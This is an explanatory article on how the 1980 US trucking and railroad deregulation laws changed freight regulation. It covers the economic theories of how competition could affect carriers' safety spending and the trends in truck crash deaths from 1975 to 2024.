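# Safety effects of US trucking and railroad deregulation in 1980

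## What did the two 1980 laws change?

In 1980 the United States ended most federal control over the commercial side of freight transport. President Jimmy Carter signed the *Motor Carrier Act of 1980*, which covers interstate trucking, on July 1 and the *Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, which covers the freight railroads, on October 14. Until then a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), had decided who could haul freight, between which places and at what price. Afterwards carriers (companies that move freight for others) and shippers (the companies that send it) settled most of these matters between themselves.

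In both laws, deregulation meant removing only economic regulation, which is government control of prices, entry, routes and services. Separate safety rules on vehicles, track, staff and operations stayed in force. Many people still feared that competition would lead carriers to save money on maintenance, training and drivers' rest, regardless of what the safety rules required.

### Control by the ICC

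Federal control began with the railroads. By the 1880s, competing companies had built more lines than the traffic could support. Most of a railroad's money is sunk in track and equipment, so each company had reason to cut prices to fill its trains. The companies formed cartels to stop the price wars, but the cartels kept breaking down. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. According to a National Academy of Sciences study that Congress requested, the act and its later amendments were meant to make pricing agreements stable and rail service more reliable.

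A railroad had to publish its prices in a list called a tariff and charge every shipper the listed price. *Deregulation and Safety* (Savage, 2003) explains that it could not offer private or volume discounts, and in practice it needed the ICC's approval to change any price. It also had to serve anyone who asked for transport at the published price, a duty called the common carrier obligation. Prices depended more on the value of the goods than on the cost of moving them, so railroads charged more to carry manufactured goods than coal or grain. Railroads eventually set prices together in committees called rate bureaus, which Congress exempted from antitrust law. A railroad also needed the ICC's permission to close a line. The ICC was slow to give it because closure would cut off shippers whose low regulated prices had often made the line unprofitable.

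The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 brought trucks into the system. As Edles recounts in *Motor Carrier Act (1935)*, it gave the ICC authority over interstate truck and bus companies, and its stated policy included preventing "destructive competitive practices". Truckers also had rate bureaus. A trucking company needed an operating certificate, and some certificates allowed a carrier to haul freight one way but not back, covered only certain goods, or barred stops at towns along the route. Some carriers had to send loads through a "gateway", a city where two of their separate route rights met, even when a direct road was shorter. Instead of getting a new certificate, a newcomer could buy an existing carrier's rights, but the ICC had to approve the deal and the price was, according to the trade publication The Trucker, "often astronomical".

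By the 1970s trucking firms were protected from new competitors and, the Academy notes, were not in financial distress, but the railroads were failing. They could not cut prices to keep the valuable freight that trucks were taking, or easily close lines that had lost their traffic. *The Success of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980* (Winston 2005) reports that their share of intercity freight, measured in ton-miles (one ton carried one mile), fell from nearly 70 percent after the Second World War to 37 percent by 1975. The Penn Central, which made up about a fifth of the industry, went bankrupt. The government combined its assets with those of other failed northeastern lines into a public company, Conrail, which received more than $7 billion in federal subsidies between 1976 and 1981. The Academy cites an estimate that railroads that were no longer financially viable earned 47 percent of all rail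 freight revenue. In 1978 the Secretary of Transportation warned that, if the trends continued, the industry would within ten years be "lacking the resources necessary for safe operation".

### The Motor Carrier Act

Congress first made it easier to enter trucking. An applicant now had to show that it was fit, willing and able to do the work, and its supporters had to offer evidence that the service would meet a public demand or need. The ICC then had to issue the certificate unless objectors showed that the service was "inconsistent with the public convenience and necessity". Established carriers could no longer show this merely by proving that they would lose traffic to the newcomer. Congress also limited who could object. In most cases, a carrier had to hold authority for the same traffic and to have carried or actively sought it within the previous twelve months. For some services, applicants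 had to show only that they were fit, willing and able. These included service to towns that no certificated carrier regularly served, packages of up to 100 pounds, and food that owner-drivers hauled in their own trucks.

Existing carriers also gained more freedom. Congress gave the ICC 180 days to abolish the gateway requirements and the limits that forced carriers onto roundabout routes, and to set up a quick procedure for broadening existing certificates. The ICC could no longer reject a price change as too high or too low if it stayed within about 10 percent of the previous year's price, and it could widen that band by up to five percentage points a year where competition was strong enough. From 1984, rate bureaus could no longer discuss or vote on prices for hauls that a single carrier performed alone, though they could still discuss general increases based on average industry costs.

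Under the trucking law, carriers still needed certificates and filed tariffs, and the ICC could still act against predatory or discriminatory prices. But according to the Cato Institute, the ICC under Darius Gaskins read the law as removing most of its authority over trucking, so the change was more abrupt than the text alone would suggest.

The law also added safeguards. It required at least $750,000 in liability cover for heavy trucks hauling freight for hire between states, and $5 million for the most dangerous cargoes, such as bulk explosives and poison gas. The Secretary of Transportation could allow lower amounts during a two-year transition. Small-package carriers, which could enter the industry more easily than most, had to follow the federal truck safety rules across their whole operation, including lighter vehicles, if they ran even one heavy truck. Congress tightened the truck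 safety laws again several times during the 1980s.

### The Staggers Act

Congress began reforming railroad regulation with the Railroad Revitalization and Regulatory Reform Act of 1976. The act let the ICC exempt some commodities from regulation, made it easier for railroads to close loss-making branch lines, and gave them some freedom over prices where they faced competition. The industry's finances did not recover, and Congress went much further in 1980.

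Under the Staggers Act, a railroad may charge any price it chooses unless it has "market dominance", meaning that it faces no effective competition for the traffic in question. A dominant railroad's price must be reasonable. To prevent most disputes, Congress added a numerical test that divides the revenue from a shipment by its variable cost, the part of the cost that rises and falls with traffic. The regulator cannot find market dominance if the result is below a threshold, which Congress set at 160 percent for the first year and allowed to rise to between 170 and 180 percent. It eventually settled at 180 percent. So if moving a carload adds $1,000 to a railroad's costs, a shipper cannot challenge a price below $1,800 as too high. A shipper can challenge a higher price, but wins only if the regulator finds that effective competition is missing and that the price is unreasonable. Nobody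 can challenge a price as too low if it covers variable cost.

The Academy considers the legalization of confidential contracts the radical part of the law. A railroad and a shipper could now agree privately on price and service, and traffic under such a contract was free of economic regulation while the contract ran. Congress also told the ICC to exempt traffic whose shippers needed no protection from market power, and the ICC quickly exempted all boxcar and container traffic. *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*, a review from the early 2000s, reports an official estimate that only about 16 percent of rail traffic was still under price regulation by the mid-1990s. Railroads could no longer set prices jointly unless each took part in the haul. Deadlines for ICC decisions made mergers and line closures easier.

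Congress kept the review of prices for shippers with no alternative, the common carrier obligation for traffic outside contracts and exemptions, and the approval requirement for mergers and closures. When it abolished the ICC at the end of 1995, it transferred these powers to a new Surface Transportation Board.

Rail safety had its own statute, the Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970, and its own regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). According to Savage, in the 1970s, while the track of many poor railroads was decaying, the FRA sorted track into six categories, each with a maximum speed and a detailed engineering specification, and hired inspectors who could seek penalties for violations. This safety regulation did not depend on the ICC's control of prices, and it continued after 1980.

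Congress wanted the rail law to raise carriers' earnings and the trucking law to increase competition. It found that railroad earnings were the lowest of any mode of transport and foresaw a capital shortfall of $16 billion to $20 billion by 1985. The new rail policy included promoting a safe system "by allowing rail carriers to earn adequate revenues". In trucking, Congress objected to regulation that had kept newcomers out and produced "some anticompetitive pricing". It also wrote that efficient, well-managed truckers should earn adequate profits, but more rivals and lower prices were bound to cost some established firms money. If safety depends on a carrier's finances, there was reason to expect the two laws to affect it differently.

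### Prices and profits after 1980

After 1980, the number of trucking firms grew and many shippers paid less. *Transportation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1988), a summary of a conference at Northwestern University, reports about 19,000 more trucking firms than when the 1980 trucking law passed. In contract carriage, where a trucker works under a continuing agreement with particular shippers, average revenue per ton-mile after inflation fell by 1.33 percent a year from 1977 to 1980 and by 3.99 percent a year from 1980 to 1984. For shipments smaller than a truckload, one rate bureau's figures show prices holding steady, but published tariffs are a poor guide to what shippers paid because almost all carriers were discounting from them.

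At the twenty largest trucking firms, the average operating ratio (operating expenses as a percentage of revenue) rose from 94.0 in 1980 to 96.4 in 1985, so the margin left from each $100 of revenue fell from $6.00 to $3.60. Fuel prices fell over the period and carriers had contained their labor costs, so Moses and Savage attribute the decline to lower revenue. Much of the full-truckload business went to small firms, presumably because they charged less.

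Rail prices also fell, which surprised many observers because some academics had forecast that shippers would pay more. According to the Academy, the largest railroads' average revenue per ton-mile fell from 6.9 cents in 1979 to 3.4 cents in 1995, in 2013 dollars. Profits still rose because costs fell and traffic grew. Winston reports that return on equity rose from under 3 percent a year in 1971–80 to 10.7 percent in the 1990s, and *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980* reports that return on investment rose from about 2 percent in the 1970s to around 7 percent. In 1995 the largest railroads carried 44 percent more ton-miles than in 1979, with 60 percent fewer employees and 35 percent less track.

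### How to measure a change in safety

Changes of that size make accident figures easy to misread, because the number of accidents tends to rise with traffic even if each trip is as safe as before. Researchers therefore divide the count by a measure of exposure, usually the miles that trucks or trains travel, to get an accident rate (for trucks, a crash rate). If crashes rise from 100 to 120 while mileage doubles, the count goes up by 20 percent but the rate falls by 40 percent. The rate is the better guide to how safely carriers operate, although the count is still the right figure for total harm.

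Whether an accident rate rises or falls can depend on the measure of exposure used to calculate it. Savage divides railroad employees' deaths by hours worked, trespassers' deaths by the national population, and deaths at road crossings by the number of registered motor vehicles. If the largest railroads had had as many accidents in 1995 as in 1979, their accident rate per ton-mile would have fallen by about 31 percent, based on the Academy's traffic figures. The rate per train-mile would have fallen by only about 5 percent, because each train carried more. The rate per employee would have risen to two and a half times its 1979 level.

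Reporting thresholds can also distort railroad accident counts. An accident that injures nobody is counted only if it does enough damage in dollars, and before 1975 regulators did not adjust that threshold for inflation. With a fixed limit of, say, $1,000, a derailment that did $800 of damage would go uncounted one year, but an identical derailment a few years later, at higher repair prices, would count. Inflation alone raises the recorded number, so comparisons that reach back before 1975 need caution unless they use deaths, which have no dollar threshold but are rarer and so vary more from year to year.

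Even a sound accident rate does not show a law's effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the law. Nobody can observe the second part, called the counterfactual, so researchers usually estimate it by extending the earlier trend. The gap between a raw change and an estimated effect can be large. Real rail prices fell by 65 percent after deregulation, but the survey that Winston relies on credits the Staggers Act with at least a third of the fall, possibly much more. Some of the rest came from a long-run shift toward bulk freight, which has lower rates per ton-mile regardless of deregulation. Congress also deregulated airlines, in 1978. Large jet carriers had 36 percent fewer accidents in 1979–87 than in 1970–78, but Moses and Savage do not credit deregulation with the drop, because aircraft and air traffic control had been improving for forty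 years.

Extending the old trend is especially doubtful for the railroads. They were heading toward more bankruptcies and quite possibly nationalization, so any estimate of what would have happened without deregulation has to include a guess about how much the government would have spent on the track of any railroads it took over.

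## How could competition make a freight carrier more or less safe?

A carrier pays for safety before anything goes wrong. Brakes, track repairs, training and rested drivers cost money every year, while a crash may come next month, in ten years or never. Economists describe the carrier's decision as a balance between these costs. It chooses its yearly safety spending, s, to make this sum as small as possible:

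s + p(s)D

p(s) is the chance of a serious crash during the year, which falls as the carrier spends more on safety, and D is the loss the carrier itself bears if the crash happens. The carrier keeps spending until the next dollar would save it less than a dollar of expected loss. It therefore stops short of perfect safety, as would a carrier that paid for every injury it caused.

Competition can affect safety even though it isn't in the formula. It can change how much of the loss falls on the carrier or how much cash the carrier has for repairs, and it also changes which carriers stay in business.

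### Bankruptcy and the loss a carrier bears

Suppose p(s) = 0.08 exp(−s/2000) for each truck. This formula and the dollar figures derived from it below are invented. A truck with no safety spending has an 8 percent chance of a serious crash each year, and each additional $2,000 cuts the remaining chance by about 63 percent. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives the level of spending that minimizes it, s = 2000 ln(D/25,000).

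If a serious crash does $1,000,000 of harm and the carrier pays for all of it, the carrier spends about $7,400 a year on each truck and p is 0.002, or one crash in 500 truck-years. If the carrier has only $100,000 to lose, the same crash bankrupts it and leaves the victims unpaid for the rest, so D is $100,000. The carrier then spends about $2,800 and p is 0.02, ten times as high. A carrier with $25,000 or less to lose spends nothing.

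Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay what it owes its victims "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed that, as in the example, injurers with fewer assets generally take less care when the law makes them liable for all the harm they cause, and those with very few assets take none. Injurers with few assets also enter risky businesses too readily, because others bear part of the cost.

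In the example, the poorer carrier saves about $4,600 a truck by spending less on safety. The expected harm from its crashes rises from $2,000 to $20,000 a year, and other people bear $18,000 of that. If competition pushes prices down toward costs, this carrier can underbid the careful one by about $4,600 a truck, and the careful carrier may lose the business.

Even a carrier that ignores claims has a reason to avoid crashes. Savage (2011) points out in *A structural model of safety and safety regulation* that an owner-operator (a driver who owns the truck) stands to lose one of his largest assets in a crash, and an injury could end his working life. But bankruptcy lets him escape the claims of shippers and bystanders, which can be large, since only 15 percent of the people who die in US truck crashes are in the truck.

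Shavell's 1986 model treats care as effort, but carriers mostly pay for it in cash. If a crash would bankrupt a firm, any cash it hadn't spent on safety would go to the victims, so safety costs the firm less than the amount it spends. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, cites work by Beard (1990) on this effect and accepts that it could in theory make a poor firm take too much care, but adds that it matters less when accidents are unlikely, as they are for most trucks in most years.

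A more basic objection is that carriers may not know p(s). Savage (2013), in *Reflections on the Economics of Transportation Safety*, describes the production of safety as something of a black box. Most accidents in complex systems follow a chain of failures, so a manager who cuts the training budget has no ready way to tell how many more crashes will result. The formula is better at predicting whether safety spending will rise or fall than how much carriers will spend.

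### What insurance changes

Insurance can restore the missing incentive if the insurer can see how careful the carrier is and sets the premium to match. In the example, a policy covering the full $1,000,000 would cost p(s) × $1,000,000 a year. The carrier with $100,000 now pays for the whole risk through its premium, so it spends $7,400 on safety and $2,000 on insurance. If it cut its safety spending back to $2,800, its premium would rise to $20,000.

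If the insurer charges every carrier the same premium, a fully insured carrier gains nothing by preventing a crash. In the model, its safety spending falls to zero, which is less than it would spend without insurance. Real policies leave some losses with the carrier, so insurance still reduces safety spending in practice, but by less. Shavell adds that paying the premium leaves the carrier with less money to lose in a crash.

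Insurers have only partial information about a carrier's safety. Moses and Savage (1990) wrote in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that airline premiums usually followed the whole industry's record rather than each airline's. A trucking insurer can count a carrier's past claims, but serious crashes are rare for any small firm, and a carrier can skip maintenance without the insurer noticing.

Carriers with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In one of Shavell's examples, someone with $30,000 considers insuring against a liability of $100,000. Because 70% of the premium would cover losses he would never have to pay if he were uninsured, he may well not buy it. This is an argument for making insurance compulsory, as Congress did for interstate trucks in 1980.

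Even under a safety standard, a carrier that won't fully compensate its victims can undercut one that will. Suppose that inspectors force every carrier in the example to spend $7,400 on safety. The carrier with $100,000 still sets aside only $200 a year for crashes, while the one that means to pay its victims needs $2,000, so the first can charge $1,800 less. In his 2011 model, Savage finds that a strict standard without compulsory insurance lowers the crash rate but can drive out the carriers that would have paid compensation, leaving the remaining victims with nothing.

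### Why competition might make carriers less safe

Shippers can compare carriers' prices more easily than their crash risks. If shippers could not tell careful carriers from careless ones at all, no carrier could charge extra for being careful, and careful carriers would lose money or stop being careful. In practice, freight shippers can tell them apart to some extent. Savage (1999), in *The Economics of Commercial Transportation Safety*, argues that freight shippers know much more about their carriers than airline passengers do, because many shippers deal with a few carriers every day and constantly settle small claims for loss and damage.

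Shippers mostly learn from those claims how safe their cargo is, and they have less reason to pay for the safety of other drivers. A company that ships delicate machinery wants a careful carrier to protect its cargo, but one that ships gravel can choose the cheapest. Horrace and Keane (2004), whom Savage cites, found the worst crash rates among carriers of grain, livestock feed, coal, coke and fresh produce. Most of these goods are cheap or hard to damage, but a loaded coal truck is as dangerous to a passing car as any other loaded truck.

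Price regulation may have hidden this weakness. *The Effects of Safety Practices, Technology Adoption, and Firm Characteristics* (Dammen, 2005) describes an argument from Lave (1968) that if the ICC held prices above the competitive level, carriers may have spent more on safety than they would have in an open market. Deregulation would then have lowered safety even among honest, solvent carriers. Most of the people who die in truck crashes are not the carriers' customers, which weakens the case some economists would make that lower safety is no loss if customers prefer the lower price.

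Carriers that shippers trust can exploit that trust. The usual analysis comes from Klein and Leffler (1981) and Shapiro (1983), and Savage applies it to trucking. A new careful carrier has to charge the same as a careless one until shippers recognize the difference. After that, it charges slightly more than its costs. This premium gradually makes up for the early loss and gives the carrier something to lose by cheating.

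To continue the invented example, suppose that building a reputation takes a year and money earns 10 percent. The careful carrier loses $4,600 a truck in its first year and then earns $460 a year above its costs. If it secretly stops being careful, it gains $4,600 once but loses the $460 every year from the following year on. At 10 percent, $460 a year forever is worth $4,600, so cheating brings no net gain. Cheating becomes profitable if shippers take two years to notice instead of one, if price competition cuts the $460 to $300, or if the owner plans to close the firm next year anyway.

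Many people in 1980 feared "fly-by-night" firms. Savage explains that the Interstate Commerce Commission's limits on entry had kept the same firms in business for years, so they had reputations to protect. With open entry, a firm could pose as a careful carrier, charge a careful carrier's higher price, and leave before its customers found out it wasn't one.

The savings from poor service are hard to measure. Savage reports one estimate that truckers whom shippers rated highly had costs 6 to 7 percent higher than truckers with lower ratings. The ratings did not cover safety. But the gap is larger than the $3.60 that the twenty largest trucking firms kept from each $100 of revenue in 1985. If safety accounts for even part of the gap, carriers would have been really tempted to cut back on it.

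New firms may also be dangerous through inexperience, which Savage thinks is a more common cause than greed. A new owner knows right away what tires and training cost but may not learn for years what a crash costs. If he believes a $1,000,000 crash would cost him $250,000, he spends about $4,600 a truck on safety instead of $7,400, and his crash risk is four times as high as it should be. Insurance premiums can correct this mistake early, since they charge him for crash risk before he has had a crash.

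An established firm close to bankruptcy has a different reason to cut back on safety. Spending less on maintenance saves money immediately, and if the firm avoids a crash, the savings may keep it in business until conditions improve. It has little to lose from a crash because it was likely to fail anyway. Competition pushes more firms close to bankruptcy, as it did in trucking after 1980.

Regulation can also push firms into financial distress. Savage's classic example is the eastern and midwestern railroads of the 1960s, which let their track decay while the ICC still controlled their prices. Shippers were slow to notice because track wears out gradually. Savage blames poor management as well as regulation. Deregulation offered these railroads a way out of financial distress, so the theory predicts that it would make them safer, even though it predicts more danger in trucking.

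The last way competition could make a carrier less safe is by changing its workforce. Before 1980 many trucking firms had union labor, and open entry was likely to bring in non-union competitors. According to the labor economics Savage draws on, an employer in a competitive labor market needs to offer only enough safety to attract the last worker it hires, who may be young and willing to take risks. A union bargains for its existing members, who tend to be older and more cautious. If safer working conditions also mean safer trucks on the road, replacing union firms with non-union ones would raise the crash rate.

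### Why competition might make carriers safer

Profit does not appear in the formula, so two carriers with the same D and the same p(s) should spend the same on safety even if one earns far more. Dammen reaches this conclusion for trucking, as Golbe (1986) had for airlines. In Dammen's model, the level of profit affects safety only if the carrier's financial condition changes its costs or its crash risk in some other way. Supporters of the Staggers Act, by contrast, expected higher profits to pay for better track.

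A carrier's financial condition can affect its safety if it cannot borrow. Suppose a carrier in the example would pay for the whole $1,000,000 loss and wants to spend $7,400 a truck, but has only $5,000 a truck and no bank will lend it the rest. Its crash risk is then about 0.0066, more than three times what it would choose if it had the money. Higher profits would close the gap. They also raise D, because a carrier that expects good years ahead has more to lose from a crash that could put it out of business. Both effects reverse when profits fall. Once a carrier can afford all the safety work that pays for itself, higher profits need not make it safer.

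Carriers also have their own reasons to avoid crashes. A derailment destroys the railroad's cars and track and blocks the line for other trains, and a truck under repair brings in no revenue. Carriers have had to compensate shippers for lost and damaged goods since a 1906 amendment to the Interstate Commerce Act. In a competitive market, a carrier with unusually high crash costs cannot raise its prices to cover them without losing customers. Savage also expects some carriers to offer a high level of safety to avoid competing on price with the cheapest carriers.

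It is less clear that customers punish a carrier after a crash. Most research concerns airlines, where crashes make headlines and there are good data on revenue and share prices. Savage considers this discipline "not totally persuasive" in general, although some well-known companies have never recovered from a safety scandal. Truck crashes get less attention, so the effect is probably weaker for trucking.

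Deregulation could improve safety most directly by letting carriers move freight in safer ways, even if their incentives didn't change. Once the ICC stopped forcing trucks through gateway cities and onto roundabout routes, a carrier could drive fewer miles for the same load. It could also choose an interstate highway over an older two-lane road, where oncoming traffic and junctions make crashes more likely. Railroads became free to sign contracts with large shippers, which made it easier to run unit trains. These carry one commodity from origin to destination without being broken up, so they need less switching, the sorting of cars in yards. According to Savage, about 70 percent of collisions and 60 percent of derailments happen in yards and sidings, so a railroad that switches less should have fewer accidents even if its track and crews are no better.

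### Risk per mile and total harm

All of these mechanisms affect the risk of a given trip, but lower prices also increase the amount of freight, so the number of crashes can rise even while the rate per mile falls. Trucking could then be safer for each shipment but more dangerous for people who live beside the highway.

Competition can also add risk by moving freight from rail to road, because trucking causes more deaths than rail for the same amount of freight. This holds even if both industries are as careful as before, and comparing crash rates within trucking would not reveal the extra deaths. Boyer (1989), cited by Savage, estimated that deregulating both industries had shifted enough freight to trucks to cause between 30 and 230 extra deaths a year. The range is wide because it is hard to estimate how much freight would have shifted without deregulation.

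More carriers and more traffic also strain roads and inspectors. Moses and Savage proposed a framework for airlines in which safety depends on companies' incentives, government surveillance and shared infrastructure. Deregulation changes the incentives immediately, but the government may take years to hire inspectors or add capacity. They count a decline in safety as an effect of deregulation only if it would remain after the government had adjusted. If more inspectors would have prevented the decline, they consider it the government's failure.

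### What each route predicts

Researchers can look for a different pattern in the data for each route.

| Route | What should follow if it matters |
|---|---|
| Customers cannot see safety | Careful carriers earn little or no extra for their care, and safety spending falls once price competition begins |
| Short-lived firms trade on a false reputation | Firms that soon leave the industry crash more than firms that stay, even if their managers are experienced |
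| Inexperienced firms underrate crash costs | New firms crash more at first, and the same firms improve as they age |
| Nearly bankrupt firms escape claims | Maintenance falls and crashes rise as a carrier's finances worsen |
| Non-union firms replace union ones | Non-union carriers crash more than union carriers on similar work |
| Profits pay for maintenance | Investment rises after earnings do, and accidents from worn track or equipment fall most |
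| The carrier's own losses reward care | Carriers that bear more of the cost of a crash have fewer crashes |
| Freer routing and less switching | Trucks drive fewer miles per load, and yard accidents fall as switching does |
| Lower prices bring more traffic | Total crashes fall less than the crash rate, or even rise |

If financially weak carriers crash more, it may be because they can escape paying victims' claims or because they lack the cash for repairs. Insurance could help separate these explanations. Where insurers base each carrier's premium on its own safety record, a carrier can no longer ignore victims' claims. The link between weak finances and crashes should then shrink if escaping claims was the cause, but remain if lack of cash was, because a higher premium does not help a carrier pay for new brakes. Crashes also cost money, so they could be the cause of a carrier's weak finances.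 Comparing a carrier's finances in one year with its crashes in the next reduces this problem, although bad management may still cause both the losses and the crashes.

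## Did deaths in truck crashes rise after 1980?

Deaths in truck crashes fell after 1980, and no year since has matched the peak of 1979, the last full year before the Motor Carrier Act. By 2006, trucks were driving about twice as many miles as in 1980, and deaths per mile had dropped by more than half. The reasons for the decline are much harder to determine because cars, roads and emergency care improved over the same years, and some freight moved to trucks from the railroads, where it would have caused fewer deaths.

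### The first years

The federal government has kept a census of fatal road crashes since 1975. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, uses it to count deaths in crashes involving large trucks (those with a weight rating above 10,000 pounds). The deaths and mileage below come from IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Large trucks* (2026), and the last column shows deaths divided by mileage.

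| Year | Deaths | Truck miles (billions) | Deaths per 100 million truck miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4,483 | 81.3 | 5.51 |
| 1979 | 6,702 | 109.0 | 6.15 |
| 1982 | 5,229 | 111.4 | 4.69 |
| 1985 | 5,734 | 123.5 | 4.64 |
| 1990 | 5,272 | 146.2 | 3.60 |
| 2000 | 5,282 | 205.5 | 2.57 |
| 2006 | 5,027 | 222.5 | 2.26 |
| 2007 (new mileage method) | 4,822 | 304.2 | 1.59 |
| 2009 | 3,380 | 288.3 | 1.17 |
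| 2022 | 5,969 | 331.3 | 1.80 |
| 2024 | 5,340 | 329.6 | 1.62 |

Whether deaths appear to have risen or fallen depends on the starting year. Deaths rose by almost half between 1975 and 1979, the worst year on record, and then fell steeply, but they stayed above the 1975 level until 1992.

The earlier trend is a poor guide to what would have happened without deregulation. The death rate per mile was rising by nearly 3 percent a year before 1980. At that pace, it would have reached about 7.2 in 1985 instead of 4.6, but hardly anyone would credit deregulation with the whole gap. The trend also covers only four years and begins in a recession. Regulation was already loosening before Congress acted, and Moses and Savage see the effects of new competition on trucking prices as early as 1977 to 1980.

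Almost all the improvement in the rate between 1979 and 1985 came by 1982, during two recessions. The rate then stalled for three years, and the number of deaths rose by about 500 as the economy recovered. Many new carriers were entering the industry in the same years, so people were understandably worried. Deaths were still below their 1980 level, but according to Alexander in *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety*, Brock Adams, a former Secretary of Transportation, claimed that truck accidents had increased since 1980 because carriers were spending less on safety. The rate fell again from 1986.

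The figures that Moses and Savage reported from their 1987 conference show the same improvement. Fatal accidents fell about 15 percent, from 0.064 per million truck miles in 1978 to 0.054 in 1983–85. These figures came from a paper by R. P. Schweitzer, legislative counsel to the Private Truck Council of America, who called the danger of deregulation a myth in the paper's title. He does not seem to have exaggerated the improvement, since deaths per mile fell 22 percent over the same period in the IIHS figures. The two series must cover different trucks or different mileage, because his 1978 rate of fatal accidents is higher than the IIHS rate of deaths.

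Schweitzer also reported that accidents causing property damage fell by about 30 percent per truck mile between 1978 and 1985. Carriers had to report accidents that did at least $2,000 of damage, and the Department of Transportation corrected for inflation by recounting with a limit that rose with prices. If the result is right, trucks were having fewer accidents per mile, and seat belts and better ambulances cannot be the reason, because they only help people survive accidents.

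These are also the least reliable figures. Carriers filed the reports themselves and had a strong incentive to look safe, and those that operated within a single state did not have to report nonfatal accidents to the federal government. Moses and Savage still believe the decline was real, because the rate of fatal accidents, which carriers could not hide, also fell. But it fell only about half as much, so missing reports could account for part of the 30 percent decline.

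Moses and Savage prefer to divide the deaths of car occupants in truck crashes by the miles that cars drive, a rate that fell by 21 percent between 1978 and 1985. This rate is a good measure of the risk to motorists, but not of how carriers behave, because it can fall when people drive more. By the IIHS count, the number of these deaths fell by only 4 percent over those years, so most of the drop in the rate seems to come from extra driving.

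### The record to 2024

In 2007 the Federal Highway Administration changed how it estimates mileage for each type of vehicle. Estimated truck miles rose 37 percent in one year, and the death rate per mile fell 30 percent even though deaths fell only 4 percent. FMCSA's *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022*, an annual report from the federal truck safety regulator, calls it misleading to cite truck trends that span the change.

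Corsi's *Retrospective Analysis of Motor Carrier Safety Under Economic Deregulation* (2012) reports that fatal truck crashes fell 77 percent, from 4.58 per 100 million miles in 1975 to 1.04 in 2009. If the new method caused the whole jump in mileage in 2007, the 2009 figure would be about 1.4 on the old basis, and the decline would still be about 69 percent. But 2009 was a recession year with the fewest deaths since the census began, so ending the comparison there makes the safety record look better.

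Dividing deaths in truck and bus crashes by the total mileage of all motor vehicles avoids the problem, because the new method did not change that total. The 1975 rate, calculated from the numbers in FMCSA's *Trends Table 1. Large Truck and Bus Fatal Crash Statistics, 1975-2019*, was 0.363 deaths per 100 million miles of all traffic. The rate was 0.205 in 2000 and 0.192 in 2022, so it fell by 43 percent in the first 25 years and by only 6 percent in the next 22.

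Deaths in truck crashes have risen since 2009, reaching 5,969 in 2022, two fewer than in 1980. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026) reports 5,340 deaths in 2024, 2.5 percent fewer than in 2023 but 58 percent more than in 2009.

Several things contributed to the rise. Truck mileage grew by 14 percent as the economy recovered. In 2016 NHTSA also began to count some heavy pickups as large trucks, which added 329 vehicles to that year's data. Deaths in truck crashes rose by 584 that year, and the reclassified pickups could account for more than half of the increase. Smaller trucks have contributed more recently, with FMCSA reporting that the number of trucks weighing 10,001 to 14,000 pounds in fatal crashes rose by 26 percent from 2020 to 2022. Few of these are the long-distance freight trucks that Congress had in mind in 1980, and the National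 Safety Council's *Large Trucks* notes that the national figures also include trucks in non-commercial use.

Still, truck crashes have become worse compared with other crashes. The number of drivers of cars and other passenger vehicles who died in crashes of all kinds was only 3 percent higher in 2024 than in 2009. A general increase in traffic danger cannot explain a 58 percent rise in truck crash deaths, and the reclassified pickups explain only some of it.

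The 1980 law does not explain why deaths began rising around 2009. Carriers were free to compete on price both while deaths were falling and while they were rising, so something else must have changed. Competition could have reduced safety slowly, for example by making driving a worse job until experienced people left, but the damage should then have started to show well before 2009, when interstate trucking had already been open to competition for almost thirty years.

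### Trucks compared with other traffic

The long fall in the death rate does not prove that competition was harmless either. Savage attributes much of it to changes that made all road travel safer, such as better cars, seat belts, faster emergency care and less drunk driving. Sober motorists are less likely to drift in front of trucks, regardless of how much trucking companies spend on maintenance. Among passenger-vehicle drivers who died in crashes, the share with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 percent fell from 51 percent in 1982 to 41 percent in 1990. Among truck drivers who died, it fell from 17 to 9 percent.

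Carriers also control only part of what happens in a crash. For each fatal crash in 2022, FMCSA lists the critical precrash event, the one that made the crash unavoidable or nearly so. For 63 percent of the trucks, it was another vehicle, a person, an animal or an object in the truck's lane or moving into it. For 24 percent, it was the truck's own movement or a loss of control. These figures are not findings of fault, and an alert driver with good brakes can sometimes avoid a car that cuts in. Suppose careless carriers caused 10 percent more crashes of the second kind. If the shares were similar in the 1980s, total deaths would have risen by about 2.4 percent, or fewer than 140 people a year. The annual toll often changes by more than that for no obvious reason.

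The national figures also include many trucks that the ICC had never controlled, such as those carrying farm products or working only inside a city's commercial zone, so any change among the carriers that Congress deregulated would be diluted. The record is good enough to rule out a disastrous decline in carriers' safety, but a modest one could easily go undetected.

Comparing trucks with other vehicles is one way to remove the causes they share. Savage found that the fatal crash rate of large trucks had fallen faster than the average for all vehicles. In his 1999 work, which covers combination trucks such as tractor-trailers from 1977 to 1996, he dates the faster decline to the mid-1980s. This is evidence against the view that competition made trucks much more dangerous, because their crash rate should then have improved less than that of other vehicles. But it is only weak evidence that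 deregulation made trucks safer. Gains from freer routing should have appeared within a few years of 1980, and the mid-1980s timing fits the new truck safety laws at least as well.

Improvements in car safety could distort this comparison. A loaded truck can weigh 20 to 30 times as much as a car, so seat belts and stronger car bodies may save fewer people in a collision with a truck than in a collision with another car. If so, these improvements would lower the two rates by different amounts, even if carriers changed nothing.

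Safer cars do little to protect people in trucks, but truck occupants' deaths per truck mile still fell by about 73 percent from 1979 to 2006, compared with 59 percent for the occupants of passenger vehicles in truck crashes. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from the trucks, their drivers or the roads. This doesn't show that carriers became more careful, because the same pattern would appear if truckers wore seat belts more often and drank less.

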